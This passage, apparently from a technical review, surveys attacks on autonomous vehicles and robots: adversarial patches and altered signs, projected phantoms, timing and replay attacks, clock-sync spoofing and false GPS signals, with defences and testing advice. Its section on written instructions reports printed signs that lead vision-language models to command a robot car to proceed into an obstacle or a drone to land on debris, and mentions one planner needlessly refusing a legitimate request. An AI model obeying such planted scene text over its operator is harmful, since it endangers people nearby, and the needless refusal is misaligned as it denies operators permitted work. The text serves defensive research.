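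Many small changes can add up to a large change in a score. For example, a model might compute a score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If an adversary raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, although each pixel changes by only 1% of its range. In a real network, each pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so an adversary with a copy of the model calculates whether to brighten or darken each pixel, changes them all slightly, and repeats the process.

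The camera on a moving car views a printed pattern from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works from one position may fail from the next. The adversary therefore looks for the pattern that does best on average:

minimise over δ: (1/n) × Σ L( f( g(Iᵢ, δ) ), y* )

Here δ is the pattern, and I₁ to Iₙ are images of the scene from different viewpoints and in different light. The function g draws the pattern into each image at the right size and tilt, f is the model, and y* is the label the adversary wants. The loss L is small when the model gives y* a high probability. To hide an object, the adversary minimises the score of the correct label instead. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of this form for patches. For signs with readable text, it instead counts the images on which the model gives the answer the adversary wants.

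Averaging the loss across views favours patterns that work moderately well in all of them. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 0.90 from the front but 0.05 from the side, while another gives it 0.45 from both. With the usual loss, −ln(probability), the averages are 1.55 and 0.80, so the optimiser picks the second pattern for its lower loss. Burbano and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with signs meant to steer a drone towards a crowded rooftop. Signs tailored to single images succeeded 84% of the time on those images, compared with 73% for a sign designed to work on many. On new images, the success rates were 48% for the tailored signs and 71% for the general sign.

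An adversary who can't get a copy of the target model can tune the pattern on a substitute, but it often fails on the target. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, added faint noise to pictures for AI agents that edit images. Noise tuned on Qwen2.5-VL produced the misleading plan in 85–94% of cases on that model, but in at most 14% on InternVL3 and about 1% on GPT-4o.

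### Altered signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Altered speed-limit signs fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported a much broader test on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

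The experimenters reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, and tuned each one on two substitute detectors. They tested the attacks on stop signs, which two of the cars recognised, and 25 mph speed-limit signs, which three recognised, giving 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph from about 50 m away, on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun. They repeated the drives with unaltered signs as a control, and the cars recognised these every time.

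Twenty-eight combinations failed on all three runs. The other two succeeded on all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. Three failed runs can't rule out a moderately reliable attack, since one that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. But the failure of 28 combinations is good evidence that these attacks don't work on most cars, at least in bright light and at low speed.

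Part of the explanation may be that some cars store a sign once they have detected it. Wang and colleagues showed a real sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars had kept the detection. Such a car has to detect a false sign only once for the attack to work, but a pattern that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign.

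Suppose a car makes ten independent attempts to detect a sign and stores any sign it detects. A pattern with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign on each attempt hides it on all ten only 35% of the time, while a false sign with a 10% chance of being detected on each attempt is detected at least once 65% of the time. Real attempts are less independent because successive frames look alike. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50–90% to 6.6% or less under a measure that accounted for storage.

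Storage can't explain all the failed attacks, however. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were against a car that did store them. The experiment measured the sign display that the driver sees, and as Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out, a misreading doesn't always affect the driving.

### Pictures of things that aren't there

*bAdvertisement* (2022) defines a phantom as a two-dimensional representation of an object that an attacker uses to deceive a driver-assistance system. A projected pedestrian needs no optimised pattern, because the model detects the shape of a person, as its designers intended, and the system then treats the picture as someone standing in the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) draws the same distinction in its design for a test in which a projector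 casts false lane lines onto the track for eight seconds of each run.

*MobilBye* (2019) presented an early version of the idea, a camera attack that a drone could carry out on a Mobileye driver-assistance unit. The best-known experiment followed a year later, when Nassi and colleagues published *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems). According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises a Wired article, images that lasted as little as 0.42 seconds affected a commercial Tesla system, and 0.125 seconds was enough for a commercial Mobileye system. The effects included halting and reporting the wrong speed limit.

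At 20 m/s, a car travels 8.4 m in 0.42 seconds and 2.5 m in 0.125 seconds, so a driver could easily miss a projected phantom that lasts only that long. These durations show how brief a phantom can be, but not how often one that brief works, so they can't be compared with the success rates for altered signs. Measuring a success rate would require repeated runs, along with control runs in which the projector showed a harmless image.

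Three of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested stored a sign for at least a minute, though it was visible for only one second. This storage could let a brief phantom affect a car long after the phantom disappears. But the test used a real sign, so it doesn't show whether those cars would have accepted a projected one.

An adversary can also print a phantom instead of projecting it. In *bAdvertisement*, the attacker breaks into a network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed. The attacker doesn't have to be at the roadside, and the poster can affect every susceptible car that passes, but unlike a half-second projection, it leaves evidence behind.

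### Written instructions in the scene

Some robots choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Both the operator's command, given as text, and a notice on the wall, captured in an image, influence the model's answer. The image doesn't show who wrote the notice or whether that person has authority over the robot. In a *prompt injection*, an adversary exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat as information. The model may then choose the wrong action even if it reads every word correctly.

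Burbano and colleagues tested such signs with a small robot car. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. They put a printed sign with an instruction to proceed either on the second vehicle or beside it, and varied the light and the positions of the sign and vehicle. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed for 88% of the photographs with the sign on the vehicle, 93% of those with the sign beside it, and 4% of those without a sign. For InternVL2.5, a smaller model, the corresponding figures were 54%, 42% and 17%.

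The camera and signs were real, but the models were responding to photographs, so these rates describe their commands rather than collisions. In the control runs, the experimenters removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank sign would have been a better control because it would have separated the effect of the words from that of an extra object in view. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead.

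In a closed-loop test, run only in simulation, a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris. Without any added sign, it chose the clear roof every time. When a sign on the debris-covered roof labeled it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the rooftop task on still images, GPT-4o followed well-chosen words in plain black and white 26% of the time, but followed poorly chosen words in optimised colours only 6% of the time. Optimising the colours of the well-chosen words raised their rate to 73%.

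A follow-up used the kind of control that the robot-car experiment lacked. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot's workspace and asked three models to plan a sorting task in which fruit belonged in the blue basket. A paper note near the baskets carried either one of 20 misleading messages or, as a control, "Have a nice day!" The misleading notes misled GPT-4o in 27% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%, while the control note misled none of them. The robot arm didn't carry out the plans.

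Ordinary labels, such as one naming a default fruit basket, never worked. Notes attributed to an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. More detailed commands didn't necessarily protect the system. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator's command spelled out the rule, but never when the command left it out.

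The experiment's 5,670 trials covered 567 distinct combinations of image, command and model. The experimenters ran each combination ten times at a setting that makes the answers nearly repeatable, so the repeats add little independent evidence. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Other follow-ups tested attacks in settings further from a working robot. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied teams of robots but inserted the text of the notices directly into the model's input. It calls its success rates an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists simulation as the only test environment for PINA, a 2026 attack on navigation agents.

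Chang and colleagues' case study with a physical robot arm showed two opposite errors. Without a defence, the GPT-4o planner ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved a toy. In another scene, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around".

### Defences and attacks adapted to them

*Adversarial training* adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to resist similar changes. It protects less against changes that differ from the training examples, and little against phantoms, because the model still has to recognise real people who look like the projected one. Burbano and colleagues note that training a model for a specialised task doesn't by itself make it resistant, and leave adversarial training of such models for future work. Much of the evidence on defences comes from outside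 autonomous systems. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 115 papers on defences, 82 of which concerned computer vision in general.

Compressing an image can remove faint noise before the model processes it. In the image-editing tests by Chang and colleagues, JPEG compression cut the success rate of misleading noise from 94% to 3.6%. When they tuned the noise to change little under the same compression, the success rate rose to 8%. This adaptive attack was fairly weak, because the tuning preserved the noise without checking that the compressed image still produced the wrong plan, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. Compression also doesn't protect against a readable sign, because the sign stays legible.

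A depth check can expose many phantoms. Suppose a projector draws a box on the road so that, to a camera 1.5 m above the ground, it looks 1 m tall and 20 m away. The line of sight to the top of the box meets the road at 60 m, so the picture must stretch from 20 m to 60 m, where a LiDAR would measure only flat road. Movement also exposes the picture. After the car drives 10 m, the same picture looks like a box 1.2 m tall, while a real box would still be 1 m tall.

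*Ghost Attack* (2026), which uses floating images to deceive face recognition, describes missing depth as a weakness that such systems share with driver assistance. But a depth check can't tell a real stop sign from a picture of one on a billboard, because both are flat, so the system also needs context, such as the sign's size, its height above the road and whether the map shows a junction. An adversary can still put a false sign where a real one would be plausible, or use a solid object, perhaps one built to fool camera and LiDAR together.

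The main defence against written instructions is to separate the operator's command from what the camera captured. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three versions of this defence. They told the model to ignore text in the scene, made a second call to the model to check the plan against the command, or masked all text in the photograph. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the misleading notes still succeeded.

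| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These averages understate the risk, because an adversary would choose the note that works best. Even when told to ignore text, GPT-4o followed two of the 20 notes every time the command spelled out the sorting rule. These cases account for about half of its remaining failures. Masking kept every note from working, but a robot that can't read labels is of little use for sorting medicines or finding a warehouse shelf.

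Chang and colleagues try to block misleading text in an image while keeping useful text. One call to the model lists all the writing and symbols in the image, a second judges whether they are a legitimate warning or a distraction, and a third makes the plan. With a GPT-4o image-editing agent, this cut the success rate of misleading text to 1–5%, depending on the style of attack, while the agent followed helpful text in 81–100% of cases. A simpler filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced both rates to zero.

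The three-call method was much weaker against optimised noise. On the Qwen model, misleading noise still succeeded in 34–56% of cases, even though the attackers hadn't tuned it against the defence. Chang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would have to fool both the call that reads the scene and the call that judges it, but neither they nor Samarakoon and colleagues tested such an attack. The two extra calls also take time. If each took half a second, they would add a second to every decision, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m.

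### Physical trials and harmless look-alikes

A physical trial should vary distance, angle, light and speed, because success in one set of conditions is weak evidence of success in others. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign at 5 mph (2.2 m/s), but only 2.5 seconds at 20 m/s. At ten detection attempts a second, it makes about 220 attempts at the lower speed and 25 at the higher one. If the car stores the signs it detects, a slow trial will therefore make hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a fast road, and make false signs look more effective. Faster driving also blurs the image, which could help or hinder either attack, so only trials at realistic speeds can measure the overall effect.

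The number of runs determines how much a failed attack proves. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, while 30 in a row lower that limit to about 10%. Testing every combination of three angles, three light levels and three speeds 30 times would take 810 drives. It is more practical to run each combination a few times, then use most of the remaining drives on the conditions where the attack came closest to working. Drives with an unaltered sign need the same variety of conditions, because if a car misses ordinary signs at dusk, any attack meant to hide a sign would look successful then.

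Testing a defence on harmless objects that resemble attacks shows how often it raises false alarms. For altered signs, these objects include real signs with graffiti, dirt or stickers. For phantoms, they include posters of people, road signs in shop windows and the emergency vehicle lighting that *PaniCar* (2025) treats as a threat to driver-assistance perception. Even a low false alarm rate matters because harmless objects vastly outnumber attacks. If a car passes 10,000 harmless posters and signs for every malicious one, a defence that wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones raises 100 false alarms per attack, and each could make the car brake needlessly or miss a stop sign.

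Tests of how a model responds to written instructions need a blank sign, a neutral note and helpful notices as well as misleading ones. A sign that reads "turn right" may direct traffic around a blocked road or send a car off a cliff, so the test has to judge the resulting action in its setting. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 without a defence followed none of the misleading text, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful text. It would have received a perfect score on a test that used only misleading notes.

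## Delayed, replayed and wrongly timed information

An adversary can mislead a system with an accurate range reading or camera image by changing when it arrives or what time the system assigns to the measurement. The system then applies the data to the wrong moment. Checks on content do not detect this, because the content is correct.

### Event, stamp and arrival

Every report has three relevant times. The *event time* is when the sensor took the measurement, the *stamp* is the time written in the report, and the *arrival time* is when the report reaches the software that uses it. Suppose a radar measures a range at 10.00 s, its clock runs 0.03 s fast, and the message takes 0.05 s to arrive. The receiving software has only the stamp, 10.03 s, and the arrival time, 10.05 s, so it calculates that the reading is 0.02 s old when it is really 0.05 s old.

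An adversary can't change when a measurement took place, but can interfere with the other two times in several ways.

| Interference | What it changes | How a true value misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Arrival | If the system treats the report as current, it places the object where it used to be |
| Replay | Arrival, and usually the stamp | An old report takes the place of a current one |
| Reordering | Arrival of some reports relative to others | Ranges of 47 m and then 45 m arrive in reverse, so an approaching lorry seems to back away |
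| Selective dropping | Arrival, which never happens | The system extrapolates from older reports and misses a change of speed |
| False clock | Stamp, on every report that uses the clock | The system applies each value to the wrong moment |

A system can correct the order of reports by holding them briefly and sorting them by timestamp, but a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 m during a 0.2 s wait. Sequence numbers let the system detect a missing report but not recover its contents. If a car and the lorry ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s and the lorry brakes at 5 m/s², losing one second of readings leaves the car's estimate of the gap 2.5 m too long and its estimate of the closing speed 5 m/s too low.

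Timestamps can be inexact even without an attack. A spinning LiDAR sweeps the scene over a fraction of a second, so one timestamp for the whole scan can't be right for every object in it. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset recorded by cooperating vehicles, scored how well camera and LiDAR data lined up from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Pairing the data by timestamp alone gave an average score of 0.37. Using the average time at which the laser points hit each object raised it to 0.46.

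### From a timing error to a position error

The basic formula is

position error = relative speed × timing error

If an object crosses the road at 20 m/s and one of two sensors runs 0.1 s late, the positions they report for the object differ by 2 m, and the system may take it for two objects. For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, the difference is only 15 cm.

When a car is turning, a delayed reading also misplaces even parked cars. At 20 degrees per second, a reading 0.1 s old is off by 2 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of an object 50 m away about 1.7 m sideways.

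A system can correct for a delay it knows about. With an accurate timestamp, the car in the earlier braking example could subtract the distance it travelled during the 0.5 s delay. Even if it was braking at 5 m/s² but assumed a constant speed, the remaining error would be ½ × 5 × 0.5², or about 0.6 m, instead of 10 m. An adversary who also falsifies the timestamp can restore the full error.

### Clocks that agree on the wrong time

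Stamps from different sensors are comparable only if their clocks agree. Over a network, a sensor usually sets its clock by exchanging messages with a master clock. The master sends a message at T1 by its own clock, and the sensor receives it at T2 by the sensor's clock. The sensor replies at T3, and the master receives the reply at T4. If the two trips take equally long, the amount by which the sensor's clock is ahead is

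offset = ((T2 − T1) − (T4 − T3)) / 2

If the clocks already agree and each trip takes 1 ms, the formula gives (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. If an adversary then delays every message from the master by 200 ms but not the replies, the formula gives (201 − 1) / 2 = 100 ms, so the sensor sets its correct clock back by 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, this makes the positions it reports wrong by 2 m. In general, the error is half the difference between the two trip times.

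Authentication doesn't prevent an adversary from delaying a message, because the message is unaltered and its signature remains valid however long it takes to arrive. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Barreto and colleagues showed that a device inserted in the line can shift a clock set by any packet-based synchronisation protocol without the protocol detecting it. A later defence, PTPsec, looks for uneven delays by timing messages around closed loops in the network. The same clock records when each message leaves and returns, so the measurement doesn't require two clocks to agree.

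Limiting the round-trip time also helps, because the clock error can't exceed half the round trip. If a car's network rejects exchanges that take longer than 1 ms, an adversary can shift a clock by at most 0.5 ms, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 1 cm. Delays on long-distance networks vary much more, so the limit there has to be looser.

Signatures do help against an adversary who impersonates the master clock. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this impersonation on a small car-style network that replayed recorded camera and LiDAR data. An extra computer on the network advertised its clock as the best, and the others adopted it as their master. It then repeatedly set the time back. The camera and LiDAR computers recovered at different rates, which put the sensors out of step with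 each other, as a shared error alone would not have done. The software then paired data from different moments whose timestamps were within its 0.1 s tolerance.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that false satellite signals can also shift the clocks of instruments that monitor power grids. In *Time Synchronization Attack and Countermeasure for Multi-System Scheduling in Remote Estimation* (2019), sensors use satellite time to take turns transmitting. If their clocks disagree, their transmissions can collide, so a false clock can cause reports to be lost as well as stamped with the wrong time.

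### Camera and LiDAR out of step

Driving software commonly pairs a camera image with the LiDAR scan that has the closest timestamp, if the two timestamps differ by no more than a set tolerance. Shahriar and colleagues' DejaVu attack targets this step. They tested it on two detection models by delaying the camera, the LiDAR or both by up to five frames. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones. The table gives the scores for cars.

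| Delay | MVXNet, KITTI dataset | BEVFusion, nuScenes dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera, one frame | Almost unchanged | 7.4% lower |
| LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | Almost the same as LiDAR alone | 9.6 |

On KITTI, the one-frame LiDAR delay also cut the score for pedestrians from 87.6 to 34.2 and for cyclists from 73.2 to 32.9. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes separate experiments in which Finkenzeller and colleagues also found LiDAR to be much more sensitive to delay than the camera.

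BEVFusion scored worst when both sensor streams were one frame late and so still matched each other. Much of the loss must therefore come from comparing old data with the present scene, rather than from the mismatch between sensors that the attack's name suggests. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the loss. If a 4 m car is placed 1 m behind its true position, its box shares 3 m of a combined 5 m with the correct box, an overlap of 60%. Under a rule that requires 70%, which is common for cars, this counts as a miss, although a driving system would still have detected a car there.

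The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a frame covers a different length of time in each dataset. KITTI's LiDAR records about ten scans a second, so one frame is about 0.1 s. In nuScenes, the LiDAR records 20 scans a second, but the labelled frames come only twice a second.

Tracking depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay on KITTI reduced MOTA, a tracking score that counts misses, false detections and confused identities, by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered the score by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%. Random delays did more harm because a tracker links each image to the one before, and they destroy the order that a constant delay preserves.

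Shahriar and colleagues tested how replayed LiDAR scans affect driving by running the Autoware software in a simulator and giving old scans new timestamps. In one scenario, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate. They did not test it on a real vehicle, and it requires access to the vehicle's internal network.

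*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) measured collision rates in CARLA, another driving simulator. The attacker could replace the current camera image, or the numerical data on speed and route, with the version from ten steps earlier, up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. Without an attack, one driving policy collided in 6.8% of episodes. When the attacker delayed a random source at random moments, the policy collided in 4.0%, a difference of seven episodes in 250 that is probably due to chance. Random delays to both sources raised the rate to 12.0%. When the attacker had learned which moments and which source to choose, the rate was 35.6%.

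A policy based on a vision-language model collided in 2% of episodes without an attack, in none with random delays and in 62% when a learned attacker chose the delays. The attacker used 24 to 27 delays per episode, about half of all steps, so a few well-timed delays may have much less effect. It was also tested against the same policy and in the same simulated town as in training.

Xiong and Chang compared these delays with an attack that altered the values in the data. The policy that collided in 35.6% of episodes under chosen delays collided in 16.8% under altered values. Another policy collided in 18.6% of episodes under delays and 32.2% under altered values. A good result on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

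Shahriar and colleagues trained a model to detect misalignment by converting images and scans into a common form and measuring their similarity. Their detector compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans and raises an alarm if the nine similarities form an unusual pattern. They report that, for constant delays, it rated a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random clean one 97% of the time on KITTI and 99% on nuScenes. For random delays, the figures were 92% and 88%. Ten pairs arrive each second, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The detector would probably miss a delay that affects both streams equally, although this kind of delay did the most damage to BEVFusion.

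Vehicles that share what they detect must also account for differences between their clocks. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) notes that many methods of correcting for delay assume that timestamps from different vehicles are directly comparable. It converts the timestamps using estimates of each clock's error, and argues that the system should account for the remaining uncertainty when judging how reliable the shared data are. The method addresses ordinary latency and clock drift, so an adversary who can influence the clock estimates might still mislead the system.

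### Replay and the secret signal

An adversary can also use replay to hide a second attack, by recording a control system's sensor readings during normal operation and repeating them while sending the machinery harmful commands. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders who play back recorded security video during a break-in.

A common alarm, the chi-squared detector, checks whether innovations are larger than they should be. For one sensor, with P and R again the variances of the prediction and the sensor, its statistic is

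g = innovation² / (P + R)

In normal operation, g averages 1. For several sensors, g is zᵀS⁻¹z, where z is the list of innovations and S is their covariance matrix. Its average is then the number of sensors. The detector raises an alarm when the sum of g over recent readings passes a threshold.

Suppose a drone is trying to hover over one spot, with P and R both 1 m² and a Kalman gain of 0.5. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated position error. When a replay starts, the filter's prediction differs from the one it made during the recording. Each step multiplies this difference by (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so only 0.1% of it is left after five steps. The innovations are then almost identical to those in the recording, and the detector can't distinguish the replay from normal operation. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*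 (2021) explains that the detector works only if the difference grows over time.

Mo and Sinopoli proposed the classic remedy in 2009. The controller adds a small, secret random signal, called a *watermark*, to every command. The filter knows the signal and includes it in the prediction, so normal innovations don't change. A replayed reading contains the effect of an old signal and lacks the effect of the new one. If the signal has variance q, the average of g during a replay of the drone's sensor rises to

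1 + 2q / ((1 − 0.25²) × (P + R))

The factor of 2 appears because both the old signal and the missing new one add to the innovation.

The watermark also disturbs the drone's flight. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) gives two measures of a watermark's efficiency, the rate at which it exposes replays and the loss of control performance. The table shows both for the drone. The last column gives the approximate number of readings needed for the expected rise in g to reach three standard deviations of its normal variation.

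| Typical size of the watermark | Average g during replay | Typical distance from the target without an attack | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.08 m | No number is enough |
| 0.5 m | 1.27 | 1.22 m | About 250 |
| 1 m | 2.07 | 1.58 m | About 16 |

At ten readings a second, the smaller watermark takes about 25 seconds to expose a replay and makes the drone wander 13% farther. The larger one takes less than 2 seconds but makes the drone wander 46% farther.

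Later designs try to improve detection for the same loss of control performance. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) compares the probability of a reading if it responds to the latest watermark with its probability if it is replayed. This test makes better use of the secret than g does, because g records only the size of an innovation. The design then balances detection against control performance, measured as usual in such systems by a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) develops the approach for the supervisory systems that run industrial plants.

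A watermark works only while it is secret. An adversary who can read the commands and has a good model of the drone can calculate the missing response and add it to the recording. The defender must also be able to influence what the sensor measures. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues rejected watermarking for Melbourne's pedestrian counters for this reason. A car can't control how the lorry ahead of it moves, but small changes in the car's own speed or steering would show up in its readings of every fixed object.

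### Estimating a state when stamps may be false

Li and colleagues take a different approach, which limits how far any one sensor can move the estimate. They start by turning a false stamp into a false value. If a sensor takes a reading y(t) at time t and the adversary changes the stamp to s, the estimator receives

y(t) = y(s) + (y(t) − y(s))

The part in brackets is the error. In the lorry example, a timestamp that is 0.5 s late has the same effect as adding 10 m to a correctly timestamped reading. Li and colleagues treat a dropped reading as one with an infinitely late timestamp, and an invented reading as one with both a false value and a false timestamp. A single defence can then deal with all four attacks.

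Each sensor gets its own local estimate, which the method advances to a common time and combines with the others. In the simplest case, where every sensor measures the same quantity x with a variance of 1, the combination chooses x and a correction eᵢ for each sensor to minimise

Σ [ ½ (yᵢ − x − eᵢ)² + γ |eᵢ| ]

The correction eᵢ absorbs any error that looks like an attack. The penalty γ keeps eᵢ at zero unless the reading differs from the estimate x by more than γ. Any difference beyond γ goes into eᵢ and does not move the estimate.

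For example, four sensors read 45 m and a fifth effectively reads 55 m because its timestamp is false. A plain average gives 47 m. With γ = 2, the fifth sensor's pull can't exceed 2. The other four balance that pull when 4 × (x − 45) = 2, so the estimate x is 45.5 m. If the fifth reading were 145 m, the average would be 65 m, but the estimate would still be 45.5 m.

A smaller γ limits the effect of attacks more tightly but starts to discount noisy sensors that have not been attacked. Li and colleagues prove that, if γ is large enough and there is no attack, the result is identical to the ordinary Kalman estimate.

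The error is guaranteed to stay bounded only under strict conditions. Besides the limit on corrupt sensors described earlier, the set of corrupt sensors can't change over time, the system must follow a known linear model, and the noise must be bounded. Gaps between readings can't exceed a maximum length and must avoid certain values. For instance, a sensor that samples a one-second oscillation exactly once a second gets the same reading every time and can't detect the oscillation.

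Li and colleagues simulated a power network with 42 sensors and attacked four of them, each by a different method. False time stamps were 0.01 to 0.05 s late. The ordinary Kalman filter developed a very large error, while the error of their own filter stayed below the theoretical limit. They chose the false values and time stamps at random, so the simulation doesn't show how their filter performs under a worst-case attack, although their proof covers any attack that meets its conditions. An attack on a master clock would usually violate the proof's conditions, because it corrupts the time stamps of every sensor that uses the clock.

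### Testing for timing errors

A timing test should vary delay, jitter (random variation in delay) and order separately, one source at a time. Testing only the camera would have missed almost all of MVXNet's weakness, and testing only constant, equal delays would have missed most of the tracker's. Further runs should delay several sources at once, by both equal and unequal amounts. Delays should be measured in seconds because the duration of a frame differs between sensors.

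Each delay also needs testing at several closing speeds. At 10 m/s, the 0.5 s delay in the braking example only used up the margin, but at higher speeds it caused a crash. Varying the speed also helps identify the source of an error. An error that doubles when the speed doubles probably comes from timing, while one that stays the same probably comes from the range reading.

The test equipment needs an independent reference clock that doesn't take its time from the network or satellite signals under test. If the logs use the car's own clock, an attack that shifts that clock also shifts the log timestamps, so the logs don't show the error. Measuring position to within 10 cm at 30 m/s requires a reference accurate to about 3 ms. The engineers also have to decide which data should match. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for designers to specify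 this explicitly, which gave more accurate measures of misalignment in a camera and LiDAR system.

Runs without added delay show how much misalignment the system already has. Random delays are reasonable for testing ordinary network faults, but in the CARLA tests they caused far fewer collisions than deliberately chosen delays. Some runs should therefore place the delay where it does the most harm, such as in the last second before the car has to brake.

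## False positions of the system and of the objects around it

A car with accurate clocks and sensors can still brake in the wrong place if it places itself or other objects incorrectly. The error may be in its own position, or only in the position of another object. Its frames of reference may also be misaligned, so that it assigns correct measurements to the wrong locations.

These errors affect different measurements. As in the earlier braking example, an error in the car's own position affects its distance to everything on its map, but not the radar's range to the lorry ahead. A false position for the lorry affects only the car's distance to the lorry. If the radar points 1 degree away from the direction the software assumes, the car misplaces everything the radar detects but still correctly places what the camera detects.

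An error about the system's own position can also cause an error about the objects around it. Xu, Han and colleagues describe an attack on a car that uses its position to decide which part of the camera image to search for a traffic light. When several lights are in view, a false position can make the car obey the wrong one, even though the camera has recorded them all correctly.

### How a receiver works out its position

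A GNSS satellite broadcasts the time at which it sends each signal and its own position at that moment. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and calculates

distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time)

Light travels about 300 m in a microsecond, so an error of one microsecond in the arrival time makes the distance wrong by about 300 m. The receiver's clock is rarely that accurate, but its error adds the same amount to every distance. The receiver therefore needs signals from four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error.

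A simpler case with two unknowns shows what a counterfeit signal does. A receiver stands on a straight line between two transmitters 1,000 km apart. Its distance from the left one is x, and its clock error adds e to both measured distances:

d₁ = x + e

d₂ = 1,000 km − x + e

Subtracting d₂ from d₁ removes the clock error and gives x = (1,000 km + d₁ − d₂) / 2. If an adversary makes the first signal seem one microsecond later and the second one microsecond earlier, x grows by 300 m and the clock error doesn't change. If both signals seem one microsecond late, x stays the same and the receiver's clock is wrong by a microsecond, which is how false satellite signals produce the false times described earlier. Changing only the first signal by one microsecond shifts the position by 150 m and the clock by half a microsecond.

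All receivers that accept counterfeit signals from a single transmitter calculate the same position, wherever they are. The trip from the transmitter delays all the signals equally, and a receiver treats an equal delay as clock error. This is why ships many kilometres apart can all appear at the same airport.

Civil GPS signals are easy to imitate. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, explains that they are unencrypted and follow a published specification, while military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable.

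False satellite signals can take over a receiver gradually or abruptly. In a gradual attack, they at first agree with the true signals and then drift away, shifting the position the receiver calculates. An abrupt attack starts with jamming. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) that a jammed receiver loses the true signals, searches for anything that resembles them, and locks onto the stronger false ones.

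Losing the signal before a sudden jump in position can widen a filter's gate, the limit beyond which it rejects measurements that are too far from its estimate. The filter may then accept a jump it should normally reject. If the system's uncertainty about its position grows from 1 m to 100 m during an outage, a gate of three standard deviations will accept a jump of nearly 300 m.

### The drone and the yacht

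Two trials by the University of Texas showed that an adversary could give a system a false position outside the laboratory. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the university's researchers tested a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering automatically about 18 m above the ground when false signals from 620 m away took over its GPS receiver. The signals indicated that the drone was moving, so its flight controller flew it the opposite way to compensate, without any human decision.

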